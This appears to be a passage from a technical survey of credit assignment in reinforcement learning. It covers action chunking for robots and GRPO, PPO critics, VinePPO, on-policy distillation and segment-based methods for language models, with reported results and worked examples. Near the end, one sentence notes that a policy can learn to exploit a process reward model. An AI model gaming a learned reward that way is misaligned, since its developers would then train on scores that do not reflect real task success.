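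In discounted tasks with no fixed end, the best spacing changes more slowly. It is roughly proportional to $B^{-1/5}$, so the learner should measure twice as often only when it has 32 times as much data. The constants depend on the system, so Zhang and colleagues suggest finding the best spacing with a small budget and extrapolating with these rules. They tested eight simulated control systems, including walking robots, and the best spacing generally fell as the budget grew, with the one exception of a double pendulum balanced upright.

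### Action chunks in robot learning

Many recent robot policies predict a *chunk* of actions and carry out the whole chunk before using new observations. A chunk is an option whose policy ignores everything that happens while it runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) introduces Q-chunking, which trains a value function for whole chunks. It uses the option update with $k$ fixed at the chunk length.

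Q-chunking removes a bias that n-step returns have when the data come from an older policy. Suppose an action leads to a return of 10 if the robot continues well and 2 if it continues badly, and the data contain both cases equally often. The n-step estimate for the action is 6, even if the current policy would always continue well. Q-chunking gives the two action sequences separate values, 10 and 2, so the policy can pick the better one.

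Li, Zhou and Levine tested chunks of five actions on 25 simulated manipulation tasks. The robots trained first on recorded data and then for a million steps on new experience. The final success rate averaged 86 per cent with chunks, compared with 58 per cent for the same algorithm with one-step updates and 57 per cent with n-step returns. On the hardest tasks, which involve four cubes, the rates were 77 per cent with chunks, 3 per cent with one-step updates and 36 per cent with n-step returns.

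Better credit assignment only partly explains the results. With chunks, the robot arm also paused less often and explored more of its surroundings. The chunks also had to resemble the recorded behaviour. When an algorithm without this constraint used chunks instead of single actions, its success rate fell from 67 to 61 per cent.

On tasks with three cubes, performance improved as the chunk length rose from 1 to 10 actions. With chunks of 25, the robot learned faster at first but ended with a lower success rate, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. Long chunks make the robot react too slowly, and they are harder to learn because the network has to predict many actions at once.

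Q-chunking has a bias of its own if the recorded robot reacted to events during a chunk. Suppose a box opens on the left or the right at random, and the recorded robot watched and then reached for the open side. Every recorded reach succeeded, so the chunk "wait, then reach left" gets a value of 1. A robot that carries out this chunk without looking succeeds only half the time.

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, bound the damage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference in probability between where a chunk led in the data and where it leads when the robot repeats it without looking. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and the data include the best policy's chunks. If $\varepsilon$ also holds for data from the best policy, the learned policy falls short of that policy by at most

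$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^h)},$$

where $h$ is now the chunk length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $h = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is about 3 on a scale that goes up to 100. In the example with the box, $\varepsilon$ is at least one half, and the bound says nothing useful.

Their remedy is to learn values for long chunks but train the policy to choose only the first few actions. A second value function estimates how much a short chunk can earn if the best available actions complete it. The reward still travels back many steps per update, for example 25, while the robot can look again after every five actions, or after every one. The table gives average scores out of 100 on six long simulated tasks, with training on recorded data only:

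| Task | One-step updates | n-step returns | Same chunk length for values and policy | Long chunks for values, short for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | **98** |
| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | **92** |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | **34** |
| Humanoid in a maze | 0 | **95** | 48 | 92 |
| 4-by-5 puzzle | 19 | 93 | 20 | **96** |
| 4-by-6 puzzle | 19 | **91** | 28 | 83 |

Separate lengths were best on four of the six tasks. Unlike in the earlier experiments, n-step returns beat ordinary chunking on five of them, so removing the bias of n-step returns was not always worth the loss of flexibility.

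### Choosing the length in each situation

A single chunk length rarely suits a whole task. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a robot can safely use long chunks while its arm moves through empty space, where they also propagate rewards back faster. Near an object, the robot needs short chunks because small errors can have irreversible effects.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExRL*, let a robot learn this from experience. An existing policy predicts 50 actions, and a small added network decides how many of them to carry out before the policy predicts again. The existing policy doesn't change. The table compares the learned lengths with fixed ones on real robots:

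| Actions before looking again | Stacking a cube | Folding clothes | Inserting a power plug | Organising parts (stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 125 |
| 10 | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 25 | 69 of 125 |
| 50 | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 25 | 46 of 125 |
| Learned | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 22 of 25 | 104 of 125 |

Learning to stack cubes took about ten minutes of physical practice. The robot carried out fewer actions at a time near objects than in free motion, about half as many in simulation and about a quarter as many in the real insertion task. The number also depended on the quality of the predicted actions. In one simulated task, success rose from about 30 to nearly 90 per cent when the added network received the predicted chunk as well as the scene. Learning was better when the update accounted for each chunk's length than when it treated every decision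 as one step.

There is some disagreement about how to choose the length. One version of ExRL picks the length with the highest estimated value, but *Adaptive Q-Chunking* argues that comparing raw value estimates across lengths doesn't work. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its estimates by executing different lengths of the same chunk from the same state, and found that the estimates ranked the lengths better than chance. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) needs only state values, which are simpler to learn, but it requires fresh data from the current policy.

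The robots did badly when they looked again after every action, and Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute a similar pattern to the human demonstrations from which robots learn. People rely on memory, for example of how long they have already paused, while most robot policies see only the latest one or two camera frames. With a long chunk, the robot can carry out the plan without that memory. Looking again after every action generally worked best when the demonstrations came from a program that used only the current state, and it also worked best when the policy could see a long enough history. Some of the benefit of long chunks therefore comes from making up for missing memory and is unrelated to credit assignment.

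### Longer actions for language models

A language model can treat a run of several tokens as one *macro action*, which mainly changes how credit is assigned. *MA-RLHF* (2024) applied this idea to training on human feedback. A language model loses less flexibility this way than a robot does by chunking its actions, because the model still writes one token at a time and sees each one, and no outside information arrives before it finishes the answer.

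Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and gets one score at the end, and the learner uses generalised advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discounting. The last TD error, which contains the score, has a weight of $0.95^{499}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-12}$, in the first token's credit, so credit for the early tokens depends almost entirely on estimated values. With macro actions of five tokens, the answer has only 100 actions and the weight is $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.006. This is still small, but it gives the score some direct influence on credit for the start of the answer.

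For language agents, "hierarchical" can refer to a ranking of goals instead of longer actions. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with HERO, a method that ranks solving the task above saving tokens. The agent still decides turn by turn, but wasteful turns lower its credit, much as a deliberation cost penalizes extra decisions.

HERO compares an attempt's token use with that of other attempts at the same task that had the same outcome. It also penalises the turns in which the model's wording was most predictable, because these more often contained repeated tool calls, errors or aimless searching. The weight on saving tokens is

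$$w = 0.3 \times \frac{p - 0.6}{0.4},$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the task. Below a success rate of 60 per cent, the weight is zero. HERO also never gives a successful attempt negative credit or a failed one positive credit.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model on 500 real software issues. GRPO, the standard method in the comparison, assigns credit to each attempt as a whole by comparing its score with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

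| Training | Issues solved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.8% | 4.5 million |
| GRPO | 37.4% | 6.8 million |
| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 million |
| HERO without penalties for single turns | 37.8% | 4.9 million |
| HERO without comparing whole attempts | 39.0% | 6.0 million |
| HERO without ranking the goals | 29.2% | 2.1 million |

Without the ranking, the agent used less than half as many tokens but solved fewer issues than it had before training.

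## Token, step and whole-answer credit in language model training

GRPO is now the standard way to train language models on problems with checkable answers. It assigns credit at the coarsest level, giving every token in an answer the same amount. Other methods start from the same final score but work out separate credit for each token or step, which requires a second network or much more generated text.

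### The same credit for every token

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a score $R_i$. Every token in answer $i$ then gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer scores 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a right answer gets $+1.73$ and each token in a wrong one gets $-0.58$. If all eight answers have the same score, every credit is zero.

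Subtracting the mean reward removes the noise from some prompts being harder than others, but noise within each answer remains because every token still gets credit or blame for everything else the model wrote.

GRPO doesn't estimate the effects of individual steps, so it avoids errors in those estimates, but it has some smaller biases. The group mean includes the answer's own score, which multiplies the average update by $1-1/G$ without changing its direction. The leave-one-out baseline that Ahmadian and colleagues describe avoids this. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. With large groups, a prompt with a success rate of 10 per cent gets about 1.7 times the weight of one with 50 per cent, so training no longer maximises the average success rate exactly. Some versions also divide each answer's update by the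 answer's length, so a token in a failed answer of 4,000 tokens gets half the penalty of a token in a failed answer of 2,000.

Generating the group of answers takes the most compute. GRPO trains on all the answers and also uses them to calculate the baseline, so it needs no second network.

### A critic for every token

PPO usually gets its credit from a *critic*, a network that estimates the value function. The critic learns to predict the final score from every point in an answer by minimising

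$$\sum_t \big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. Generalised advantage estimation then turns the predictions into credit, with the actual score in place of the value after the last token. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's credit is the change in the critic's prediction when the model adds that token, so the critic's errors become bias. At $\lambda = 1$, they add no bias, but the noise from later tokens returns.

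PPO generates no extra text, but training and storing its critic takes a lot of compute and memory. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a critic as large as the policy.

The critic's task is also hard. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* points out that the critic has to judge what a right answer would be and predict how the current policy will continue. Its training data help little because every point in an answer has the same target. If one sentence ruins a good solution, the sound reasoning before it also has a target of zero.

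### Fresh completions from the middle of an answer

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the critic with sampling. From an intermediate point $s$, the current policy completes the answer $K$ times, and the average score estimates the value of that point:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The learner must be able to restart from the middle of an attempt, which most reinforcement learning environments don't allow. To restart with text, the model only needs to reread the unfinished answer.

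The completions come from the current policy, so the estimates are unbiased, but with few completions they are noisy. In the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task with $p = 0.8$, an attempt might get the first nine choices right and the tenth wrong. The table compares the credit from three methods for this attempt. Whole-attempt credit is the score minus the expected score, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The last column gives the standard error of each estimate.

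| Choice | Whole-attempt credit | Exact change in value | Estimate from 8 completions per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | −0.107 | +0.027 | +0.027 ± 0.16 |
| Ninth (right) | −0.107 | +0.16 | +0.16 ± 0.22 |
| Tenth (wrong) | −0.107 | −0.8 | −0.8 ± 0.14 |

Eight completions are enough to find the mistake, but they can't reliably show that the first choice helped.

The method also has to generate a lot of text. Suppose an answer has ten steps of equal length, and the model writes eight completions from the prompt and eight more from the end of each step except the last. If each completion is as long as the rest of the original answer, together they are as long as 44 full answers. GRPO could generate the same amount of text and train on 44 more answers.

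### How often whole-answer credit has the wrong sign

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used completions like these in *FORKGRPO* to check whole-answer credit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens. Such models can fill in tokens in any order, but here the model worked from left to right, like an ordinary language model. The researchers split each 256-token answer into four segments at three points in its first half, and sampled eight completions from each point.

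During the first ten training steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 8 to 38 per cent of segments in failed answers raised the estimated chance of success, although whole-answer credit penalised them. In successful answers, only about 1 to 5 per cent of segments lowered that chance.

He and Li's measurements look very different. In successful solutions to harder problems, 32.6 per cent of steps had a negative estimated effect. In failed solutions, 30.2 per cent had a positive estimated effect, which is within the range that Jia, Zhou and colleagues found.

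Some of the difference between the two studies' results for successful answers probably comes from the number of completions, which was 128 per point for He and Li. Suppose a step has no effect, and the chance of success is 98 per cent both before and after it. With eight completions from each point, the two estimates are usually equal, and the step looks harmful only 13 per cent of the time. With 128, ties are much less common, and the step looks harmful 41 per cent of the time. Both studies' percentages therefore include some steps that did no harm.

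The diffusion study also can't find a wrong sign in the last segment, because the credit there is the actual score minus the value before that segment. This difference is never negative in a successful answer and never positive in a failed one.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues tested how reliable eight completions are by comparing them with 32. The change in value had the same sign as with 32 completions in 92.3 per cent of cases when they used eight, and in 74.4 per cent when they used two. Both figures are somewhat too high because the smaller samples came from the same 32 completions.

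The wrong signs that whole-answer credit assigns in individual answers are noise rather than bias, so the learner needs more answers to average them out.

Separate credit for each segment is worthwhile only if its own noise is small enough. The paper proves that the separate estimates are more accurate than any single credit for the whole answer if

$$M > \frac{1}{2H},$$

where $M$ is the number of completions per point, $H$ is the average variance of the true value changes within an answer, and scores are 0 or 1. With eight completions, this guarantees an advantage only if the value changes have a standard deviation above 25 percentage points.

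The method shrinks small estimates to limit the noise. With eight completions, an estimated change of 25 percentage points is halved, while one of 10 points is cut to 14 per cent of its size. This reduces false credit but also biases credit for small real effects towards zero.

The effect on accuracy was modest. The next experiment started from a model that had already had GRPO training and gave it ten more updates, with five runs per setting. Each prompt had a budget of 32 answers and completions:

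| Intermediate points | Samples per point, including the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 89.1% |
| 1 | 16 | 89.4% |
| 3 | 8 | **90.3%** |
| 7 | 4 | 89.9% |

More points allow finer credit but leave fewer completions to estimate each value. More of the points also fall late in the answer, where the outcome is often already settled.

About half of the gain doesn't depend on segment credit. With three points, comparing only the completions from the same point gave 89.7 per cent, using only segment credit gave 89.5 per cent, and using both gave the best result.

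### The same progress signal for attempts, turns and tokens

Methods that differ in granularity usually differ in other ways too, but *ProCredit* comes closer to isolating the effect of granularity. It trains agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps, where a program checks whether the final state is right. It runs the same checks after every turn and defines progress as the fraction that pass. Suppose the user wants one alarm set earlier and two others switched off. An agent that changes the time and switches off one alarm has passed two of the three checks, although the attempt still fails.

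Each turn earns half of the change in progress, and the outcome adds 1 for success. In the turn-level version, the credit for turn $t$ has two parts. One compares the attempt's total score with other attempts at the task, as in GRPO. The other is based on

$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1}),$$

where $R$ is the outcome, $\Phi_T$ is the final progress and $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the progress before the turn. A turn gets no credit for progress that earlier turns made, but its credit still includes the luck of later ones.

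The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that the agents completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Signal and unit of credit | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, whole attempt (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Outcome and progress, whole attempt | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Outcome and progress, milestones | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| Outcome and progress, turns | **71.5** | **78.2** | **78.7** |
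| Outcome and progress, tokens | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |

Adding progress to the score of the whole attempt didn't help consistently. Crediting progress to individual turns raised completion by 6.1, 3.4 and 2.2 percentage points over whole-attempt credit with the same total score. The turn-level version also adds a second term to the update, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of changing the unit of credit.

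Turn-level credit scored 8.3 points higher than token-level credit for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher for the 9-billion-parameter model, but the two were about equal for the largest model. Only the gap for the smallest model is clear, because the token-level results for the two larger models varied by about four or five points between runs.

The token version is also a weak form of token-level credit, because it splits each turn's progress reward by position. The first token of a turn gets almost all of the reward, and the last gets none. If a tool call sets an alarm and its decisive part is the time at the end, the time gets less credit than the opening words. The experiment shows that splitting a turn's credit by position is useless or harmful, but it doesn't test credit based on what each token contributed.

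The discount factor mattered more than the unit for the two larger models. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95 reduced turn-level results by 3, 10 and 14 points, from the smallest model to the largest. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the first turn of a successful attempt gets 81 per cent of the outcome reward if the attempt takes five turns, but 36 per cent if it takes 21. The agents learned to finish sooner and lost accuracy mainly on the harder tasks, which need more turns. The milestone method uses 0.95 by default, and at that setting it did worse than GRPO for all three models. A researcher who compared the methods only at this default could have mistaken the effect of discounting for an effect of the finer unit.

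### More scores per attempt or more attempts

A developer with a limited budget can buy more scores for each attempt or more attempts. He, Chen and colleagues compared the two for an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with a Python tool. A process reward model added $k$ scores at evenly spaced points in each attempt, with $k$ set to 0, 1, 3 or 8. They define the loss as $L = -\log(\text{success rate})$ and fit

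$$L = 0.41\,(k+1)^{-0.18} + 0.11.$$

By this formula, going from no intermediate scores to eight raises the success rate from 59 to 68 per cent.

They then doubled the number of scores per attempt and halved the number of attempts, and the results stayed within half a percentage point. This is consistent with their separate formulas for scores and attempts, in which going from one intermediate score to two lowers the loss by 0.025 and going from eight attempts per task to four raises it by 0.024.

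Scores can replace some attempts, but at least one attempt is always needed. Additional scores also introduce errors from the learned model that produces them, while additional attempts add only checked outcomes.

Across the experiments, adding intermediate scores helped about as much as having 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts at the same tasks. But doubling the number of attempts reduced the avoidable part of the loss by only about 7 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for doubling the number of different tasks and 25 per cent for doubling the number of environments. A developer who can create new tasks may therefore gain more from doing so than from assigning finer-grained credit on existing ones.

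### A critic that reads other answers

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues) makes the critic more accurate by giving it other answers to the same problem, along with their scores. These show how often the model succeeds, which final answers are right and where attempts tend to go wrong. The policy never gets this information, so it doesn't need it after training.

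The critic must not receive the score of the answer it is evaluating as input. If it does, it can predict that score perfectly from the first token on, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. When such a critic was trained, its training loss fell to zero, but its values had no correlation with those of the critic trained without the score.

With the extra answers, the average error in the middle third of an answer fell from 0.29 to 0.12. The critic kept improving as it received more answers, but each doubling reduced its loss by only about 10 per cent.

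They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 new answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems:

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5% | 71.5% |
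| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, in-context critic, $\lambda = 0$ | **29.3%** | **84.7%** |

Assigning credit to single tokens was the worst option with the ordinary critic and by far the best with the better one. How well a unit works can therefore depend on how accurate the critic's value estimates are.

With $\lambda = 0.99$, credit relies mostly on the final score only near the end of an answer, although the paper describes the setting as relying mostly on that score. A thousand tokens before the end, the final score has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, and the credit comes almost entirely from value changes over the next few hundred tokens. The comparison is therefore between single tokens and long stretches of text, and GRPO represents whole-answer credit.

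The test also favoured the in-context critic, which had been trained in advance on a large set of problems with 32 answers each. GRPO didn't use this data. Fine-tuning the policy on the successful answers in the set reached only 13.0 per cent on AIME, so the extra data alone don't explain the result. But the test covered only a single short round of training, during which the critic stayed fixed. In a longer run, the critic would need updating as the policy changed. Processing many long answers at once also takes a lot of memory.

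### A teacher's score for every token

If a stronger model is available, it can supply a signal for every token without any estimate of value. In *on-policy distillation*, the model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The credit is

$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

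where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. A token gets positive credit if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does. The teacher has to process each answer once but doesn't have to write anything.

The signal has little noise because a token's credit doesn't depend on how the rest of the answer turns out. It also works when every answer fails. Its bias comes from the teacher. The average credit is zero when the student and teacher agree and negative otherwise, so training pulls the student towards the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

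Suppose the student in the ten-choice task guesses at random. The teacher picks the right option 90 per cent of the time, except on the fourth choice, where it is right only 20 per cent of the time. A right fourth choice then gets a credit of $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$, and a wrong one gets $+0.47$. A student that copies the teacher exactly raises its chance of getting all ten choices right from 0.1 to 7.7 per cent, but it gets worse at the fourth choice. An outcome reward would eventually correct that choice, although at the start the student would succeed only about once in 1,024 attempts.

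He and Li measured this bias in mathematics problems by comparing the teacher's preference for each step with the step's effect on the student's chance of success. The correlation was $+0.11$ in failed solutions and $-0.09$ in successful ones. Both correlations are weak, partly because the measured effects are noisy, but in successful solutions the teacher tended slightly to prefer the less useful steps.

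They also replaced single steps with the teacher's version and let the student continue. The teacher's steps raised the chance of success by 6.4 percentage points on average in failed solutions, but by only 0.7 points in successful ones, where the student's own steps raised it by 3.2 points.

Distillation can still provide the better training signal overall. On eight tests of mathematics, science and logic, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.8 per cent before training. Training it with GRPO for 500 steps raised the average to 50.5, while training it with distillation instead raised it to 54.0 in 100 steps. With a different student and teacher, the two methods produced almost equal scores, 58.3 and 58.4.

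Based on their measurements, He and Li used the outcome reward on successful answers and the teacher on failed ones. Their method averaged 59.4 per cent with the first student and 63.1 per cent with the second. It also adjusts the credit for each step according to how much that step raises the student's probability of the reference answer. Without this adjustment, the first student still averaged 58.8 per cent. The method's larger updates on problems that the student rarely solves mattered more. Without them, the average fell to 53.4 per cent, slightly below plain distillation.

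### Why whole-answer credit became the default

The final score is often the only signal a developer can trust. A program can check a number or run a test suite, but most intermediate steps have no equally reliable check. A process reward model can score these steps, but a policy can learn to exploit it. Whole-answer credit uses the checked score directly, without adding another model's errors.

The main weakness of whole-answer credit is noise, which developers can reduce by sampling more answers in parallel. Sampling more answers doesn't remove a critic's bias. An ordinary critic also seems to offer little benefit for the extra computation it requires. In the in-context study, PPO with an ordinary critic did worse than GRPO on all four tests at both settings of $\lambda$. He, Chen and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO benefited about equally from additional data. Lafuente-Mercado (2026),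 in *ARCA*, describes methods without a critic as already competitive.

Many of the token-credit methods that take less compute multiply the whole answer's credit by a weight for each token, for example a larger one for tokens to which the model gave a low probability. Like attention weights, these weights are never negative, so they can't correct the credit of a token for which the whole answer's credit has the wrong sign.

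Lafuente-Mercado argues that LoRA, a common training shortcut, may also hide the benefit of such weights. LoRA leaves the original model fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters. The model's output probabilities then stay close to the original ones, so weights based on them mostly reflect the original model's uncertainty rather than what training has changed. If token weights do no better than equal credit in a LoRA run, the cause may be LoRA rather than assigning credit by token.

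## Choosing where to divide a trajectory

Options and action chunks change how long the policy commits to a decision. A learner can instead leave its actions unchanged and group them into segments only when it assigns credit. All the tokens or steps in a segment get the same credit, usually the change in value from the start of the segment to its end.

Moving a boundary can change the credit for a right choice from positive to negative. Suppose an attempt at the yes-or-no version of the ten-choice task, with $p = 0.8$, has five right choices followed by a wrong one. The value rises from 0.107 to 0.328 over the first five choices and falls to zero at the sixth. With a boundary after the fifth choice, the first five choices each get $+0.220$ and the last five each get $-0.328$. With the boundary one choice later, the first six each get $-0.107$, as they would with whole-attempt credit, and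 the last four get zero.

In both cases, the two segments' credits add up to $-0.107$, the final score minus the starting value. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves this equality for language models in general. Moving a boundary never changes this total, only which tokens share which part of it.

### Rules for placing boundaries

The simplest rule is to cut after a fixed number of tokens. It needs no information about the text, but it can split a calculation or use a value estimate on a stretch where nothing changes. VinePPO cuts at line breaks, so a segment is usually one reasoning step. For agents, a turn is a natural unit because new information arrives between turns.

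A developer can also group turns by function. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) divides a trajectory into the searches up to the first hit, any later searches, and the final answer. Useful searches can then keep some positive credit even when the final answer is wrong. The grouping is only a proxy for usefulness, since a search before the first hit may have contributed nothing.

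Ideally, boundaries would isolate the points where the value changes. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) notes that this happens at only a few tokens in each trajectory. In one example from *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, the estimated value dropped when the model wrote $12!/2^{11}$ in a counting problem, well before it gave its wrong answer. In another, the estimated value rose after the model retracted an answer of 1 and wrote 1/2. But a learner can find such points only if it already has accurate values.

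Some methods detect changes using less compute. *Know When to Stop* (2026) places boundaries where the model's own intermediate answer changes, so it needs no second model. It also works on responses whose reasoning goes off track but recovers to reach the right answer. The paper contrasts this with VPPO, which uses a process reward model to find the first wrong step in a failed answer, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. For search agents, *PiCA* (2026) trains a model to estimate the chance of success after every turn and credits each turn with the relative change in that estimate. It trains this model to register progress at selected "pivot" steps.

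The most common sign is the model's uncertainty, and a short calculation shows why it is useful. Suppose the policy writes a token with probability $\pi$. Let $Q$ be the chance of success after that token and $Q'$ the average chance after the alternatives. The value before the token is $\pi Q + (1-\pi)Q'$, so the token changes the value by

$$Q - \big[\pi Q + (1-\pi)Q'\big] = (1-\pi)(Q - Q').$$

Both chances lie between 0 and 1, so a token with a probability of at least 0.9 can't change the value by more than 0.1. This is true even of a serious mistake, because a policy that nearly always makes the mistake had a low value before making it. An unlikely token may not change the value at all, for example when the model picks one of several synonyms.

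### Segment Policy Optimization

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, build a training method on this idea. For short answers, it works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, and every token to which it gave a probability below 0.9 becomes a *cut point*.
2. The method places a boundary after every five cut points.
3. As in VinePPO, completions from each boundary, here nine, estimate the value there, and each segment's credit is the change in estimated value from its start to its end.
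4. Only the cut points in the segment receive this credit. The method leaves the other tokens out of the policy-gradient update.

Segments can therefore differ greatly in length, but they contain the same number of uncertain tokens. In one example, a model had to calculate the cost of 24 maple trees at $300 each and wrote 600 × 300. It had assigned the digit 6 a low probability, so the mistake was a cut point.

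When Guo and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, their method beat PPO and GRPO by 6 to 12 percentage points. It also beat VinePPO, and took less time to generate text because it estimated values at fewer points. With a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, it roughly matched VinePPO, again with far fewer segments.

Much of the gain over GRPO came from the last step, which Guo and colleagues call a probability mask. They tested the mask with both kinds of credit:

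| Credit | All tokens updated | Only cut points updated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| Segments | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segment credit adds 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Segment credit and the mask both reduce the number of tokens that get credit for something they didn't affect, so their benefits overlap.

The mask also adds a bias. If the model gives one option a probability of 0.95, the mask drops the update when the model picks that option and keeps it when the model picks the other. A constant credit $b$, which would cancel without the mask, then changes the average update by $-0.95 \times 0.05 \times b$, so a positive $b$ pushes the model towards the unlikely option.

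In a test of segment length, placing a boundary after every two cut points (uncertain tokens) worked slightly better than the standard five, but needed about two and a half times as many boundaries. Placing one after every 100 worked much worse. Few answers to school problems are likely to contain many more than 100 cut points, so this setting is close to assigning credit to the whole answer at once.

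Guo and colleagues also compared rules for placing the boundaries. Dividing at cut points gave higher accuracy than dividing at line breaks or into three fixed-length segments, even though the cut-point version used the fewest completions.

Completing an answer nine times from every boundary is too slow for long answers, so the long-answer version of the method builds a tree. The model writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each continuation in six ways, giving 216 complete answers. The value of a segment is the average score of the answers that contain it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of the six alternatives. All the text can be used as training data. For 2,000-token answers, the tree requires generating 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate answers. Boundaries are at fixed token counts,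 which keeps the alternatives comparable in length. Guo and colleagues argue that a segment this long almost always contains some uncertain tokens anyway.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with answers of up to 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. The table shows its accuracy on MATH-500 under different length limits:

| Length limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | Segment tree |
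|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The advantage over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the limit rises. The model mainly learned to reach the answer in fewer tokens, and solved few additional problems when it had enough tokens to finish. GRPO also didn't use the probability mask in this comparison, so the mask may account for part of the difference.

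*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also cuts at unlikely tokens but keeps PPO's critic instead of sampling completions. It uses the critic's estimates only at the boundaries, so the final score passes back through fewer estimates to reach the start of the answer, as with macro actions.

### Progress towards a known answer

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, avoid both a critic and extra completions. They place boundaries so that each segment contains about the same number of tokens with high *entropy*, which means the model was undecided about what to write. At each boundary, they append the reference answer to the unfinished text and calculate the probability the model gives it. If $C_k$ is this probability after segment $k$, every token in the segment gets the credit

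$$A + 1.2\,(C_k - C_{k-1}),$$

where $A$ is the answer's score minus the average score of its group.

If two of eight answers are right, each wrong answer has $A = -0.25$. A segment that raises the probability of the reference answer from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.36, for a total of $+0.11$. A useful segment in a wrong answer can therefore get positive credit.

The probability of the reference answer is only a proxy for value, because it measures how likely the model is to give that answer immediately, not after further reasoning. Setting up a long calculation may improve the model's chances of eventually reaching the answer without making it more probable yet. Training with the progress signal alone gave an accuracy of 50.1 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for the outcome alone and 72.0 per cent for the two together.

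Wang and colleagues also compared the progress signal with human labels of good and bad steps. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.75 and 0.80 for five models. If this score is for detecting good steps, labelling every step as good would also score 0.75 if 60 per cent of the steps were good.

Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 43.6 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.0 per cent under GRPO, and 52.3 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.2 per cent under GRPO. Answers were 11 to 14 per cent shorter.

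Wang and colleagues compared segment lengths using the same training time for each. An average of four uncertain points per segment worked best. Segments with two points allowed finer credit but took so much computation that learning slowed. The slight benefit that Guo and colleagues found from very short segments can therefore disappear once the extra computation is included.

The adaptive boundaries also worked better than dividing each answer into six equal segments. The model trained with them learned faster, became more accurate and wrote shorter answers, even though the equal division had more segments.

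### Grouping steps by shared states

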